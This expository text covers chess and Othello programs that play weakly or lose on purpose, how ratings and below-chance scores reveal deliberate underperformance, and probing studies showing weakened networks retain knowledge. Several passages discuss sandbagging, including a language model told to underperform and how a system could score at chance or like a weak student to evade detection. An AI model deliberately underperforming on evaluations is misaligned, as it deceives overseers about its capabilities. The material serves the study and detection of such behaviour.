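Allie needs its opponent's rating beforehand, so it would play too weakly against a sandbagger with a falsely low rating. A program could estimate strength from the moves instead, but reliable estimates, like those of Kuboki and colleagues in Go, need many games.

*AlphaDDA* (Fujita, 2021) weakens a game program when it is ahead and restores its strength when it falls behind, regardless of who the opponent is. Fujita started with fully trained AlphaZero-style programs for Connect Four, Othello and Othello on a 6 × 6 board. Each program measures how well it is doing by averaging its network's value estimate over the last few positions. Fujita tried three ways of adjusting the program's strength.

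The first changes the number of search simulations:

simulations = 10^(−A × (v + B)), rounded up, with a maximum

Here v runs from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and A and B are constants. In Connect Four, A is 2, B is −1.4 and the maximum is 200 simulations. An even position therefore gets 200 simulations, a position with a value of 0.5 gets 64, and a certain win gets 7.

The second method randomly switches off up to 95% of the units in the network's last layers, which makes its outputs less accurate. An undamaged copy of the calculation still supplies the value estimate. The third method changes the goal of the search. When the program is winning, it prefers moves that lead to an equally bad position for itself, and when it is losing, it looks for equally good ones.

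Fujita chose the settings by playing against five programs and added three new opponents for the final test. The first method gave these results over 100 games per opponent, listed as wins, losses and draws:

| Opponent | Connect Four | Othello, 6 × 6 | Othello |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2–2–96 | 23–62–15 | 56–44–0 |
| Tree search, 300 simulations | 22–76–2 | 29–61–10 | 35–60–5 |
| Tree search, 100 simulations | 46–54–0 | 57–38–5 | 52–43–5 |
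| Simple minimax program | 68–32–0 | 96–4–0 | 59–39–2 |
| Random mover | 98–2–0 | 96–2–2 | 96–3–1 |

Some of these scores are close to even, including those against AlphaZero in Connect Four and Othello. But Fujita also counts 22 wins and 76 losses as a successful adjustment. That result implies a gap of about 210 Elo points, more than twice Allie's largest error with adaptive search.

The first two methods could not lose to the random mover, because the network still played better than chance with a single simulation or with most of those units switched off. The third method matched the random mover but lost nearly every game to the tree-search programs, because it gave up good positions to restore the balance and then could not recover before the game ended. Fujita tested AlphaDDA only against programs, and not in chess or Go. *New Bot! Zoe_ChessBot* describes a hobby project that applies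 a similar idea to chess, a Stockfish bot on Lichess that adjusts its strength to the opponent's rating and the position.

An even overall score can include very uneven results. In Othello, AlphaDDA finished 59–39 against the minimax program, winning 45 of the 50 games in which it moved first but only 14 of the 50 in which it moved second.

The errors that level the score can also look nothing like human ones. In one Connect Four game, the opponent had three discs lined up and needed one more to win. AlphaDDA's value estimate still showed a certain win, so it ran just seven simulations. Instead of blocking the line, as most children would have, it dropped its disc at the other end of the board and lost on the next move. In an Othello game, the version with the altered search goal gave away a corner, one of the most valuable squares. Its value estimate fell from 0.83 to −0.61, but two turns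 later good moves had brought it back to 0.49. An average human player does not usually alternate between expert moves and mistakes that look deliberate.

Some evidence suggests a similar mismatch in chess. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) compared games by Stockfish at depths 1 to 5 with human games at the same estimated rating. The engine kept more tactical tension on the board, while people tended to steer towards simpler or more relaxed positions. But the ratings for such shallow searches are very uncertain, so the two groups may not have been equally strong.

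## Engines that play to lose

Even with a single simulation per move, Fujita's AlphaDDA beat an opponent that moved at random. To play worse than random, a program has to look for bad moves, and finding them reliably takes a good evaluation of positions.

### Reversing the choice of move

A losing engine can score the legal moves as an ordinary engine does, then play the worst one instead of the best. WorstFish, a bot that joined Lichess in June 2021, has Stockfish 14 evaluate every legal move for a tenth of a second, or for 10% of its remaining time if that is less. According to its Lichess profile, it plays only casual games, so it has no real rating and the server shows the default 1500 for new players. Stockfish's lowest Skill Level picks from the four best-scoring moves, whereas WorstFish considers every legal move, so it can give away its queen or walk into checkmate whenever the position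 allows it.

Blunderbot works the same way. In *Blunderbot*, NikiTricky2 describes running it on Stockfish 15.1 with ten seconds per turn. If some moves let the opponent force checkmate, Blunderbot ignores all the others and plays the one that allows the quickest mate. It still needs its opponent to deliver the mate, and it lasted 13 moves against Maximum, a strong Chess.com bot, and 28 against Martin, a bot for beginners.

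Chess.com's automatic review found only two blunders in Blunderbot's loss to Martin and labeled eight of Blunderbot's moves excellent. Such labels usually depend on how much a move lowers the player's winning chances, and in a hopeless position even the worst move can hardly lower them, which is probably why so few moves counted as blunders. Counting blunders can therefore make deliberately losing play look much better than it is.

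NikiTricky2 also had Blunderbot play itself. The game ended in a draw by stalemate after 218 moves. The review counted 90 blunders and 81 missed wins.

### Losing to an opponent who also wants to lose

Losing is easy against an opponent who is trying to win, but when both players are trying to lose, each has to outplay the other. WorstFish's profile includes an invitation to try losing to it. Giving away pieces is not enough, because WorstFish avoids giving checkmate as long as it has another legal move. A person who wants to lose must reach a position where every legal move WorstFish has is checkmate. Composers of chess problems call this a selfmate.

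Players in the Lichess discussion *Anybody ever lost to worstfish?* explain how to lose to WorstFish. They capture most of its pieces but leave the queen, since something has to give mate. They block the position so that the queen has few squares to move to. Then they bring their own king close to the enemy king, preferably in a corner, and hem their king in with their own pieces so that any check will be mate. One player who tried only drew, and another lost on time.

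The method works partly because WorstFish searches for the wrong thing. Tom Murphy built the original version for a chess tournament called Elo World, which appears in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2019* (2019). Murphy pointed out that Stockfish's search assumes good moves from both sides. Suppose WorstFish has two moves, and Stockfish would score the positions after the opponent's possible replies as follows, in pawns from WorstFish's side:

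| WorstFish's move | Opponent's stronger reply | Opponent's weaker reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −3 |
| B | −9 | WorstFish's only legal move is checkmate |

Stockfish scores each move by the opponent's stronger reply. It gives A −4 and B −9, so WorstFish plays B. An opponent who wants to lose then makes the weaker reply, which forces WorstFish to win. A search designed for losing would account for that reply and choose A.

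This can even happen by accident. One of Murphy's other programs moved its king as close as possible to the enemy king and otherwise played at random. In a game against WorstFish, this program could have given checkmate but captured a piece with its queen instead. WorstFish's only legal move was to recapture with a bishop, which was checkmate and gave WorstFish one of its few wins.

Othello programmers have built programs with the goal of losing. In Othello, players trap and flip each other's discs, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Takuma Yoshida, a programmer in Tokyo, first wanted to write the strongest program possible, then decided it would be more interesting to write one that always lost. As Edogawa reported in *This AI is a perpetual loser at Othello, and players love it*, Yoshida's program lets its opponent take the valuable corners and counts a game as a success if it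 finishes with fewer discs. It trained on this goal a million times. By late November 2019, four months after its release, it had about 4,000 wins and 1.29 million losses against more than 400,000 people, or about one win in every 320 games. Edogawa doesn't say how many of those people were trying to lose, so the record alone can't show how well the program performs against them.

Egaroucen, from 2021, uses Egaroucid 5 Light, which won a contest for strong Othello programs, but tries to reduce its own discs, according to nyanyan.dev's *Egaroucen* page. The developer calls it the weakest Othello program in the world, though the page gives no match results. On nyanyan.dev's *Egaroucid* page, the developer calls the parent program, Egaroucid, the strongest in the world.

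These programs play by the normal rules and try to lose. Losing chess, also called antichess, is a different game. Players must capture whenever they can, and the first to run out of pieces wins, so a program that gives away its pieces is playing well. Mark Watkins proved in 2017 that White can always win it by opening with the king's pawn one square forward. Murphy couldn't use losing chess programs in the tournament, because in ordinary chess the opponent may refuse a free piece, and a player loses by checkmate, not by running out of pieces. But Murphy did include one program that offered its pieces and another that tried to force the opponent to take them. The second was slightly stronger because it often got rid of all its pieces and drew.

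### The Elo World tournament

SIGBOVIK is a joke conference, but Murphy really ran the tournament, as one programmer pointed out in a TalkChess discussion opened by Coulom (2019), *Elo World, a framework for benchmarking weak chess engines*. Dozens of programs took part, and every pair played more than 400 games. Some followed simple rules, such as always playing the first legal move in order of the squares on the board. Others drew a random number before each move to decide whether to play a random move or the one Stockfish chose after searching a million positions.

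Murphy started every program at 1000, went through the results in random order 20 times, and took the median rating from 19 such calculations:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, no random moves | 2644 |
| Stockfish, 1 move in 64 random | 2426 |
| Stockfish, 1 in 8 random | 1690 |
| Stockfish, 1 in 4 random | 1278 |
| Stockfish, half random | 976 |
| Stockfish, 3 in 4 random | 752 |
| Stockfish, 63 in 64 random | 463 |
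| Random mover | 439 |
| First legal move | 358 |
| Avoids mates, checks and captures | 287 |
| WorstFish | 189 |

Playing one random move in every 64 lowers Stockfish's rating by 218 points, but playing one excellent move in every 64 raises a random mover's rating by only 24. A single blunder is more likely to decide a game than a single good move. The half-random version plays Stockfish's choice at least half the time, yet it rated slightly below the 989 scored by a 1989 Chessmaster cartridge for the Nintendo Entertainment System on its second-lowest level.

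WorstFish is rated only about 250 Elo points below the random mover, which is about 2,200 points below Stockfish. The Elo formula predicts that WorstFish would score 19% against random play. Draws probably explain most of this high score for a program designed to lose. Murphy found that the weakest players mostly drew with one another and almost never won. Even when WorstFish gives away its pieces, a random mover seldom finds the checkmate.

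Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, expected something similar in games generally. They point out that many strategies aim to lose, but very few would lose to every other strategy.

The ratings also depend on which programs are included. Murphy often saw them swing when new programs joined, especially before there were any of middling strength. The gap between Stockfish and the random mover is over a thousand points wider on the Computer Chess Index, which uses different programs and a different method, than in Murphy's ratings.

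### What a score below chance reveals

As in the tests for faked memory loss, a score reliably below chance suggests something is steering the player away from the right answers. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, used this reasoning on a theft suspect who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. In more than ten trials, Tsuji showed the suspect two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set every time. Someone guessing would get ten in a row wrong about once in a thousand attempts.

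The same calculation works for questions with four options. A guesser has a 1/4 chance of getting each one right, so the chance of at most s right answers out of n is

P = Σ C(n, k) × (1/4)^k × (3/4)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to s

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. On a test of 100 questions, a guesser gets 25 right on average, and low scores have these chances:

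| Right answers out of 100 | Chance of scoring this low by guessing |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 15% |
| 17 or fewer | 3.8% |
| 14 or fewer | 0.5% |
| 10 or fewer | 0.014%, about 1 in 7,300 |

A score of 20 could easily be bad luck, but a score of 10 is very hard to explain that way. The test also has to be long enough. Guessers get every answer wrong on a ten-question test 5.6% of the time, so even a score of zero there is weak evidence of deliberate failure. With 17 questions, that chance falls below 1%.

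The score also gives a rough idea of how much the player knows. If the player deliberately avoids the right answer on a fraction a of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is (1 − a) × 25%. A score of 10% therefore suggests that it avoided the right answer on about 60% of the questions.

However, avoiding the right answer takes less knowledge than finding it. On a test with four options per question, a player that can rule out one wrong option each time, and knows nothing else, would score about 33% by guessing among the other three. It can score zero by always choosing the option it has ruled out. A score of zero therefore shows that the player knows something, but not that it could have scored 100%.

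Low scores can also have innocent causes. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, which proposes a similar test for people who fake hearing loss, warns that a score below the threshold may come from a systematic technical or procedural error. An answer key that marked wrong answers as right would produce such a score.

A fixed habit can produce a low score too. In Elo World, the program that always played the first legal move rated 81 points below the random mover, although it had no information about which moves were good. It tended to move its knights and rooks back and forth until the game was drawn. Chess moves are listed in a fixed order, and a rule that ignores their quality may happen to favour poor ones. On a multiple-choice test, designers can shuffle the options so that a habit of choosing certain letters doesn't systematically avoid the right answers.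 Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, found such a habit in a small language model, which mostly answered E, F or G when told to underperform. A low rating in chess is therefore weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than a low score on a well-shuffled test.

The method's main limit is that a careful player can avoid scoring below chance. A system that knows all 100 answers can get 25 right and look like it is guessing, or get 40 right and look like a weak student. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that a substantial proportion of people who fake an impairment deliberately answer at random, and the test misses them. It would also miss a weakened Stockfish, which plays far below its full strength but well above random play.

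### An engine that flips a coin

An engine could flip a coin before each game and play as full-strength Stockfish on heads or as WorstFish on tails. It would win nearly all its games as Stockfish and lose nearly all its games as WorstFish, so it would score about half against almost any opponent.

The Elo formula and Murphy's ratings give an estimate of how it would do. The performance rating is the rating that would normally go with each score:

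| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Expected score | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorstFish | 189 | 75% | 379 |
| Random mover | 439 | 60% | 506 |
| Stockfish, half random | 976 | 51% | 980 |
| Stockfish, Skill Level 0 | 1336 | 50% | 1336 |
| Stockfish, Skill Level 20 | 2139 | 47% | 2121 |
| Stockfish, a million positions per move | 2644 | 25% | 2453 |

The engine's rating depends almost entirely on how strong its opponents are, so it would look about as weak or strong as the pool of players it was rated in.

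It would also do very well on the test that Zhang and colleagues used for Allie, even though none of its games would be close. Against opponents rated from about 1000 to 2100, its performance rating would be within 20 points of theirs, while Allie's best version was off by 49 points on average. A small skill calibration error shows that a program wins about as often as it should, but does not measure whether the individual games are even.

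A rating can't describe this engine because of an assumption in the Elo system. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) states it in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

log-odds(A beats B) + log-odds(B beats C) = log-odds(A beats C)

The coin-flip engine is about even with both half-random Stockfish and Skill Level 0. If the assumption held, those two would be about even with each other, but by Murphy's ratings, Skill Level 0 should score about 89% against half-random Stockfish. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) gives its scale for the board game Hex a fixed point by setting perfect play to zero. This makes clear what the numbers mean, but the coin-flip engine would still have no single place on such a scale.

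Programs that lose on purpose could distort ratings even more. Two programs might identify themselves through their early moves, look up in a shared table which of them should lose, and play accordingly. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if each player can pass n bits of information to the other while either can still win, then any pattern of wins and losses among 2^n strategies (rounded down) can be produced by some set of strategies. In Go each player can pass at least 1,000 bits, so there is a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. No set of ratings could place every strategy in that cycle above the one it beats.

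Mixing strong and weak play within a game has a very different effect from mixing it between games. An engine that flips a coin before each game to play as either Stockfish or the random mover would score about 50% against Skill Level 0. Half-random Stockfish, which flips its coin before every move, should score only about 11%, because the random moves spoil games that the good moves would have won. Both engines get about the same share of their moves from Stockfish, so neither that share nor the average result is enough to describe how a player behaves.

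Results against a single opponent would not expose the coin-flip engine either, because its wins and losses against Skill Level 0 would look like those of an evenly matched player who never draws. Testing it against several opponents would expose it. A steady player of Skill Level 0 strength should score about 89% against half-random Stockfish and 1% against Skill Level 20, but the coin-flip engine would score close to 50% against both.

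Average test scores can hide the same difference. A student who knows a third of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest will average 50% (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4). A system that answers everything correctly in half its sessions and everything wrongly in the others will also average 50%. Scores from individual sessions would distinguish the two, and the system's best sessions would indicate its ability better than its average.

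If the system flipped its coin before every question instead, each session would also come out near 50%. An examiner could then tell the two apart by repeating the same questions with the options reshuffled. The student would get the known third right every time and the rest right about a quarter of the time, while the system would get every question right about half the time.

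## What a weakened model still knows

Tang and colleagues gave Maia-2 a puzzle with a checkmate in one move. With the rating input at 1100, the network assigned the mating move a probability of 22%. The probability rose to 45% at 1900, and the mate was the network's top choice at 1500 and above.

The weights are the same at every rating, so the network has the ability to find this mate. With the rating input set to 1100, it might play worse because it fails to work out relevant facts about the position, such as which squares the king can escape to. Or it might work out those facts equally well and still choose another move because weak players often do.

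Stockfish's code shows that when the Skill Level setting makes the engine play a worse move, the better one is still in its memory. In the code, which Next Chess Move reprints, Stockfish swaps the best move, at the top of its list, with the candidate it has picked, then plays the move now on top. By contrast, an engine limited to searching two half-moves ahead doesn't know about a trap that takes six, because it never examines it.

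Maia-2 has no such list. Its intermediate results are long rows of numbers called activations, and researchers need experiments to find out what information they encode.

### Reading chess facts at every rating

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, ran these experiments on Maia-2. They took positions from Lichess and ran the network on each one at eleven rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, always giving both players the same rating. They kept positions that met two conditions. First, Maia-2 had to choose inferior moves up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. Second, its move at the lowest setting had to be a blunder, meaning that it lowered the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. About 2.28 million positions met the first condition, and 1,147,280 met both.

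The researchers then defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Of these, 128 are about whether the piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The rest include forks (one piece attacking two others), pins (a piece that cannot move without exposing its king) and rooks on open files. In 93.6% of the chosen positions, the high-rating move dealt with at least one concept that the low-rating move did not.

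Jiao and colleagues used linear probes to find out whether the activations contain the concepts. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the concept as present if the total is high enough. It is too simple to do much chess analysis, so if it succeeds, the network has probably already done most of the analysis. The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept at each rating setting, using the activations after each of the network's two attention blocks, for 3,784 probes in total. Half the positions contained the concept, so guessing would have scored 50%.

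The probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, accuracy barely changed with the rating (standard deviation 0.57 percentage points). Probes trained at one rating also worked at others. Those trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate at the lowest, and those trained at the lowest were about 94.5% accurate at the highest. The rating therefore alters the activations slightly, but the same weighted sums still identify the same facts.

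Some of this stability follows from Maia-2's design. The rating enters only in the attention blocks, so the first block receives the same board features at 1100 and 1900. Each block then adds its results to the existing activations instead of replacing them, so a fact in those features will usually survive unless a block removes it. Maia-3 would be a harder test, because Monroe and colleagues attach the players' ratings to each of the 64 squares before the first layer.

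The result also depends on the kind of knowledge. In the paper that introduced Maia-2, Tang and colleagues trained probes on the model to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. After the attention blocks, these probes did better at higher ratings, but probes for simple facts, such as whether a player could capture the queen, did equally well at every rating. The probes also predicted the evaluation less well after the blocks than before them, which the researchers thought might be an adjustment for human imperfection. So at a low rating, Maia-2 may hold less information about who stands better, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. Jiao and colleagues' 172 concepts include neither overall evaluations nor plans that take several moves.

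### Recovering the better move

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use to choose its move, so Jiao and colleagues tested whether they could get stronger moves out of the low-rating activations.

Maia-2's final layer converts 1,024 activations into a score for every move. It contains 8.2% of the network's parameters and does not receive the rating directly. The researchers retrained this layer to choose the best move at all eleven settings and froze the rest of the network, so the activations reaching the layer did not change. They trained a separate final layer for each of the 71 concepts that had at least 500 positions in which the best move dealt with the concept and the low-rating blunder did not.

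In a second experiment they altered Maia-2's activations as it ran, without changing its weights. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each concept they chose up to 20 features that best indicated its presence, multiplied them by a factor between 2 and 20, and fed the result back into Maia-2. As a control, they did the same with random features.

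The table gives the share of new positions in which each version chose the best move:

| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
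| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining the final layer removed most of the difference between ratings. At the settings where the original network had chosen inferior moves, the blunder rate fell from 52.5% to 8.0% and the average loss fell from 225 to 62 centipawns.

The initial gap was so wide partly because of how the researchers chose the positions. In every one, the original network blunders at the lower of the two settings combined in the lowest band, and it is always right at 2000 and above, which the table leaves out. The experiment therefore did not test positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating. In about 22% of positions in Tang and colleagues' earlier sample, Maia-2 switched from a wrong move to the right one as the rating rose. Only half of Jiao and colleagues' candidate positions began with a blunder, so their result may apply to roughly one position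 in nine.

Retraining might also have taught the final layer to compensate for differences between low-rating and high-rating activations. Jiao and colleagues checked this by training the layer only on activations from the highest setting, where the original network already plays the best move. It still scored 80.0% at settings below 1200, so the activations at the two ends of the scale must be similar enough for one layer to find good moves in both.

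The use of a separate layer for each concept is harder to dismiss. One concept, for example, is an enemy piece on e5 with too few defenders. In every training and test position for it, the best move deals with that piece, typically by capturing it. A layer could do well just by favouring captures on e5, which narrows thirty or so legal moves to a handful.

The researchers tested each layer on positions for the other concepts, and it did worse on average than the original Maia-2 in every rating band from 1200 up. They concluded that each layer had learned to act on one concept and had not become better at chess in general. But a layer that had only learned to prefer one kind of move would also do worse on those positions. Testing positions where the piece on e5 is just as weak but capturing it is a mistake would help separate these explanations.

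In a real game, nobody tells a player which feature of the position matters, and noticing it is a large part of chess skill. The 82.8% therefore measures what the low-rating activations can support when the final layer comes with a strong hint, not how well Maia-2 would play at that setting without one.

Amplifying features gives the network a similar hint, and the researchers tuned the number of features and the amplification factor separately for each concept and rating. Still, amplifying relevant features helped far more than amplifying random ones, so the improvement did not come from disturbing the activations in general. Probe accuracy rose by only 0.86 percentage points after amplification, which Jiao and colleagues treat as practically no difference.

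The success of amplification also makes it harder to distinguish having knowledge from using it. At a low rating, the activations might encode a threat strongly enough for a probe to detect but too weakly to affect the move. Probe accuracy measures whether a fact is detectable, so it could stay near 96% while the signal weakened.

Maia-2 learned to predict the moves people play, so when it predicts a weak player's blunder, it is doing its task correctly. Anyone can bring out its better moves by raising the rating input. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that Maia-2 deliberately conceals anything, or that language models work the same way.

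### Solutions that a strong network drops

A network can find the correct move and still not choose it, even when nobody has asked it to play weakly. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a Leela network that has no rating input and learned from self-play. They applied its output layer to the activations after each of its 15 layers to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In many tactical puzzles, the correct move ranked first after a middle layer but no longer did by the final layer.

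The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. In 87% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Leela has a separate output that estimates the game's result. In 97% of the puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the network's move.

The later layers seemed to favour safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to make the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Leela's training would not have rewarded the quiet moves, because the search that supplies its training targets put an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move. The preference for safety probably works well in ordinary positions but carries over to puzzles where it hurts.

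With the same change to its activations, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in a general test set that it had not solved at any layer. So getting a correct answer by altering a network's activations doesn't prove that the network had already found it. This also applies to the amplified features in Maia-2.

### Deeper layers at higher ratings

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied where in Maia-3 the rating has its effect. The version Litman used has 23 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, each with 16 attention heads. A head is a small unit that passes information between squares. Litman removed the heads one at a time, at every hundred points from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much each removal changed the network's score for a particular move. The average depth of the computation is then

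average depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

where the sums run over all the heads. Suppose the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 a total effect of 1. The average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If the effect of layer 6 grows to 3, the average depth becomes 4, although layer 2 contributes as much as before.

Litman mainly studied forks that attack the king and queen together, in positions where Maia-3 preferred the fork at every rating. The average depth increased at all 18 steps up the rating scale, for each of the four types of piece. Other moves shifted too, including blunders that left a piece for the opponent to take:

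| Forking piece | Fork | Best other move | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | +0.52 layers | +0.22 | +0.21 |
| Bishop | +0.55 | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Knight | +0.88 | +0.29 | +0.32 |
| Rook | +0.52 | +0.26 | +0.22 |

The blunders became less likely as the rating rose, but the network's scores for them still came to depend more on deeper layers, so greater confidence in a move can't explain the shift. Longer calculation doesn't seem to explain it either, since the shift was no larger for solutions to three-move checkmates than for solutions to one-move checkmates. Much of the shift happened at low ratings. For knight forks, nearly half of it came between 700 and 1000.

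Individual heads behaved much like the layers in the worked example. One head in layer 2 had roughly the same effect on forks at every rating. Two others, in layers 5 and 7, became four to eight times more influential on knight forks as the rating rose, and together accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. The head in layer 5 appears to link valuable pieces to the squares from which a knight could fork them.

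These results could fit either explanation of weak play. Removing a head shows how much its output affects the move, but not what the head computes. The head in layer 5 might identify the same forking squares at a rating of 700 as at 2500, while later layers make little use of them at 700. That would agree with Jiao and colleagues' account. Or it might identify those squares only at high ratings, in which case the weakened model would lack the knowledge.

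Jiao and colleagues' probes can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they test for forks already on the board, not forks that a player could make next. They also studied Maia-2, where the rating enters later than in Maia-3. A probe for available forks, tested on Maia-3 at every rating, would be more informative. Until someone runs that test, it remains possible that a low rating leaves the model's knowledge of simple facts about a position intact but reduces the computation it does to find opportunities from them.

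### A skill estimate inside a chess language model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, showed that a network can learn to estimate skill without being given a rating. Karvonen trained small language models on 16 million Lichess games written as text. The models learned only to predict the next character and received no board, rules or ratings. The larger model had 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and probes could read the contents of each square from its activations with 99.6% accuracy.

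Karvonen then trained a probe on activations from turns 25 to 35 to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050, and it was right 90.5% of the time. The same kind of probe scored 69.3% on a network with random weights, so some of the accuracy comes from the moves themselves, not from anything the model learned. The skill probe worked best at the final layer, while the board state was easiest to read at an earlier layer. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board state and some possible moves while it estimates the players' skill, and that this estimate then influences which move it picks.

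To test whether the estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, v, is called a skill vector. Karvonen added it to the activations x as the model played:

new activations = x + α × v

A positive α should make the model play better and a negative one worse. Karvonen tried both against Stockfish at level 0, with 5,000 games for each setting. Half the games started from the normal position and half after 20 random moves. These are the larger model's scores, counting a draw as half a win:

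| Starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The drop to 11.9% is fairly weak evidence on its own, because many ways of damaging a network would make it play worse. Karvonen did check that over 98% of the model's moves remained legal, so the change had not simply broken it. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is stronger evidence. The vector is the same in every position, so it cannot have supplied the better moves, and the model must already have been able to find them.

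According to Karvonen, 20 random moves look like the play of very weak players, so the model continues the game as such players would. The skill probe classed 99.4% of these games as low-skilled, which supports this explanation, although a probe trained on ordinary games may be unreliable in such strange positions. The model's score stayed well below the 69.6% it achieved from the normal start. Some of the remaining gap may be real weakness, since few games in its training data would have looked like these.

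## Telling chosen weakness from real weakness by the moves

A tournament official can't read a player's activations, and neither can an opponent on the internet. They see the moves and sometimes the clock. They may want to know whether the player is a human or a program, and whether the player could do better. Either answer can go with the other:

| | Could play much better | Plays close to its best |
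|---|---|---|
| Human | Sandbagger | Honest beginner |
| Program | Stockfish at Skill Level 0 | Maia 1100 |

Proving that an opponent is a program therefore doesn't show that it is holding back, and a human opponent may be losing on purpose.

### Human or program?

Alan Turing proposed a chess version of this test in 1948, two years before the better-known one with typed questions. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) recounts that the judge plays against either a machine or "a rather poor" human player and tries to tell which. Chess suited the test because players can send their moves as text.

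*Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024) describes a similar experiment with 24 players whose Lichess blitz ratings averaged about 1560. Each player played two games against each of four opponents, starting from roughly equal positions at move 10. Every opponent took ten seconds per move, so players could not use speed to tell them apart.

| Opponent | Games in which players judged it human |
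|---|---|
| Human, rated about 1136 | 34 of 48 |
| Maia 1100 | 33 of 48 |
| Stockfish, Skill Level 4 | 18 of 48 |
| Stockfish, full strength | 12 of 48 |

Maia passed as human about as often as the human did. The players took the human for an engine in 14 games and Stockfish at level 4 for an engine in 30, so they were only about twice as likely to call the weakened engine an engine as they were to call the person one.

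Playing strength may explain part of that difference. Stockfish's conversion formula puts level 4 at about 1950 on its engine scale, far above the human opponent. The players mostly beat the human and Maia but did worse against level 4. They may have suspected whichever opponents beat them.

Style seems to have mattered too. The players thought aloud during the games and used words such as "strange" and "weird" most often against level 4. But they disagreed about what a mistake meant, with some taking a missed checkmate as a sign of a human and others as a sign of a weakened engine. Stronger players more often recognised full-strength Stockfish and more often mistook Maia for a person, though neither tendency was statistically significant.

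*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested LLAMIA, a language model that receives the internal activations of a strong chess engine, against a twin that receives the engine's advice only as text. Twelve players rated at least 1700, who had all passed a screening test, watched ten half-moves at a time without clocks and said which side was the program. They correctly identified LLAMIA in 39% of trials and the twin in 72%, and guessing would give 50%. The whole experiment had only about 120 judgments, so the 39% may not differ from guessing.

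The judges were also correct on 83% of the segments between two humans. But as Harini and colleagues describe the test, "neither" was an answer option only for those segments, so its presence may have been a clue.

The judges commented mostly on the twin's style, for example that it "never played a dubious move". In a separate analysis, the twin usually followed the engine's top recommendation. So in both experiments, people were best at noticing play that was too good. They were not asked in either experiment whether a weak opponent could have played better.

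### Signals in the moves and on the clock

People make more mistakes as positions get harder. A program that errs at random makes them in easy and hard positions alike, and Stockfish's lowest level can even fail to recapture a queen. Suppose two players each miss the engine's first choice in 20 of 100 positions:

| Player | Misses in 50 easy positions | Misses in 50 hard positions |
|---|---|---|
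| Human | 2 | 18 |
| Program with random errors | 10 | 10 |

The totals are equal, but the program misses five times as many easy moves.

Many statistics use only totals. Kenneth Regan's system for detecting cheats, which FIDE uses, estimates the probability r that a player of a given rating will find the engine's first choice in each position. It then compares the number of first choices the player really found, M, with the prediction:

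z = (M − Σr) / √(Σ r(1 − r))

If the probability r of finding the first choice is 0.5 in each of 100 positions, the player should find about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A player who finds 70 has a z of 4, roughly the level at which the system flags suspiciously strong play. A player who finds only 30 has a z of −4 and has played far too weakly for the rating. The human and the program in the table would have the same z, because the formula doesn't depend on which positions a player gets right.

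In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) add a statistic that tracks how accuracy changes with the difficulty of the positions during a game. They tested it on simulated players who received engine help. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen assisted game looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Simulated cheat | Totals only | Timing only | Both |
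|---|---|---|---|
| A little help on every move | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Honest totals, but best moves in the hardest positions | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

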